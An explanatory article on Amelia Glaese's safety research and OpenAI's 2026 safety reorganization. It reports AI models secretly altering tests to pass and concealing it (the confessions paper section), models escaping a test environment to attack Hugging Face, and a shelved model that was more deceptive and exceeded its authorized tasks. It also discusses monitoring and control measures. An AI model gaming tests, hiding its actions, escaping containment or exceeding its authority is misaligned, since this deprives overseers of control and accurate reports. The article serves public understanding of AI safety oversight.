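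Deliberative alignment tries to prevent bad behavior, while *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a paper from December 2025, is about getting a model to report it afterwards. Joglekar is again a lead author, and Amelia Glaese is the last of seven authors.

The problem comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a test, and it secretly alters the test so that the program passes. If the grader doesn't notice, the model receives a high reward and learns to do it again. Admitting this in the answer would lower the reward, so the model also learns not to mention it.

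The researchers therefore asked the model to write a confession after finishing its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, including unstated ones, says whether it followed each, and notes anything it was unsure about. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that altered the test to pass it can keep its reward for passing and earn another for admitting what it did.

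This arrangement removes the penalty for telling the truth, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. It relies on the truth being the easiest way to a good score. That is plausible for a blatant trick, which is simple to describe and hard to explain away. It is less certain when the grader can't check what happened, because a convincing false confession could score as well as a true one.

The team trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations that were not part of that training and were designed to provoke invented facts, ignored instructions, cheating and scheming. Averaged over the tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved, so the confession rate depends on how often it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have confessed in about 78% of them, but if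 it had misbehaved in only 8%, it would have confessed in fewer than half.

The training made only a modest difference, because the model often confessed honestly without it. The model can also confess only to faults it recognizes, which leaves out factual errors it believes and instructions it has misunderstood.

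## What is her role now, and why is it debated?

OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization made Glaese responsible for its safety teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told staff that he was leaving. Zeff reported that Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, would replace him as interim head and report to Glaese. According to The Next Web, Heidecke's work had covered alignment, reward systems that apply written rules, and tests for dangerous abilities. The change therefore put Glaese in charge of much of the work of both making models behave well and checking whether they do.

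It is unclear whether these reporting lines still held in December. In August an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim", but no announcement of a permanent appointment has been found. No document found from after July shows Jain reporting to Glaese.

### Should safety be part of research?

In his memo, Chen gave speed as the main reason for the change. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In his statement to Wired, he added that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

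Some faults are much easier to fix early. A safety researcher who works alongside the training team might notice within days that a coding agent is tampering with its tests, and get the grader fixed. A researcher who first sees the finished model has to ask for more training, a delay or extra safeguards while everyone else is preparing to launch.

GPT-5.6, released the same week Heidecke announced his departure, lends this argument some support. OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. OpenAI had trained it under the old structure, so having a separate head of safety hadn't prevented the problem. But the company released the model anyway, which is what worries people who want safety staff to have more power to say no.

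Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. An executive responsible for research progress will also receive the objections to it and, even acting in good faith, may settle them before anyone outside research hears about them. Glaese's own position could be awkward because she was also running Codex in February. Nobody has reported whether she kept that team, but if she did, she is responsible both for one of OpenAI's main products and for the people who may need to delay or block it.

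Zeff doesn't say whom Heidecke reported to before July, so it is hard to tell how much independence the safety teams lost. Glaese is a research executive, but she also has a background in alignment, which should help her understand a warning. It doesn't remove the pressure to launch.

Much of the suspicion comes from OpenAI's history. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. When he left, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026. Gizmodo compared the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders to that of the drummers in Spinal Tap, a fictional rock band.

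These teams did different jobs, though, so counting them together overstates the pattern a little. The mission alignment team had seven employees and existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities would be a different kind of loss. Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. It suggested, more generously, that the industry is young and developers are still learning where in the process they need safety checks.

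Dated examples of safety staff changing a model's training well before its launch would support Chen's side. The critics would have a stronger case if a launch went ahead over safety staff's written objections, or if managers cut tests short to meet a deadline. Cases that cost the company a lot of money would be the most informative, since almost any structure can produce a delay that costs little. Most of this evidence would be in internal messages and meeting notes, so outsiders have had to judge the merger by what became public afterwards.

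### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported both the claim and an OpenAI spokesperson's denial on August 18: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

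OpenAI and the Financial Times both describe separate leaders for separate risks, and they disagree mainly about whether the result is still a team. OpenAI's description is reasonable if those leaders share staff and methods and reach a joint verdict on each model, but the Financial Times is closer to the truth if they work in different groups and share little beyond reporting to the same boss. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's statement didn't name a successor, which is some evidence for the newspaper's account but not proof.

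Dividing the work could make it more effective, because specialists would sit beside the engineers who build the models, and those engineers may never act on warnings from a central risk team. But division may also leave nobody with the whole picture, and it makes it harder to tell whose job it is to declare a model too dangerous. If the July reporting lines still applied, the research leaders were two levels below Glaese. There is no known account of whether she ordered or approved the change.

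There were other signs of disorder in her area. Axios listed the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and cited Wired's description of a "messy reorganization" in the teams overseeing alignment. Glaese had been head of alignment before July, so that description may concern her work more directly than the Preparedness dispute does. Without details of who moved where, it is impossible to say whether the disorder was serious or just the usual confusion after a merger.

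The dispute attracted attention because models OpenAI was evaluating had recently escaped from a test environment onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The Next Web reported that the breakout had gone on for months before anyone detected it. If so, it began before Glaese took over the safety teams.

The incident also raised doubts about how OpenAI was rating its models. Its Preparedness Framework has two risk levels, High and Critical, and the company had treated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that Critical might require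 a more severe flaw, such as one giving an attacker deep control of an operating system. The attack may not have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, but anticipating such events was part of the Preparedness team's job.

### What OpenAI has held back since July

OpenAI restrained its models several times in the months around the reorganization. In July it paused access to a long-running model, and in early August it slowed its next model because of that model's cyber abilities. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards to release it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage.

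Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Jain said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

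This is the best public evidence that safety staff still had influence after the merger, since poor test results stopped a launch that was only weeks away. It is weaker evidence for Chen's argument for involving safety staff early enough to shape a model, because the problem apparently held up the release at a late stage, when a separate safety team could also have stopped it. It is unclear who made the decision and whether Glaese took part. OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure after the Hugging Face attack and might have delayed the model however its safety staff were organized.

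The Next Web had suggested judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. The GPT-6.1 decision was not a clear result either way, because a newspaper's reporting helped reveal it, but OpenAI's own head of safety explained the reason.

### Dissent and outside assessors

The next criticism came from David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He said AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader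 who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson and Chen both describe a company that moves quickly from one launch to the next. Chen's remedy was to reorganize safety work so it could keep up, while Robinson thought the pace itself left too little room for care. If Robinson is right, moving the safety teams to a different part of the company won't help much.

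At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

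Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time. OpenAI was still writing its rules on working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR. They said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also said that researchers' ability to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning was getting worse, and asked the company to preserve it.

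The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts of the dismissals. The letter doesn't mention Glaese, and no known source says she had any part in the decision. The researchers' warning about fear still matters to the argument over independence, because a safety team can delay a release only if its members are willing to object.

The letter also urged OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Its writers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. That did not happen, at least at first. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside groups to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The arrangements cover secure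 on-site work, discussions with employees, disputes and the publication of results.

Using outside assessors partly answers the objection to the merger, since they don't report to Glaese or Chen. But they depend on OpenAI for access, and the arrangement is only a pilot. Its value will depend on whether they can examine a model early enough to affect its release and publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

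OpenAI also announced new technical controls that month. An entry dated November 9 on its *Safety* news page introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On November 18, *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. Isolated test environments are the kind of barrier that failed in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

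### What Glaese has said

No public statement by Glaese on safety, risk or regulation since July has surfaced. Chen argued for the merger, Jain explained the shelved release, and a spokesperson answered the Financial Times. Glaese may well have spoken inside the company, or in public without being reported.

The public record doesn't show whether she asked for the combined role or had reservations about it. The February podcast was mostly about how to test coding agents, and her papers on deception and confession have many authors and concern training methods, not when a company should stop a launch. Chen's arguments shouldn't be attributed to her either.
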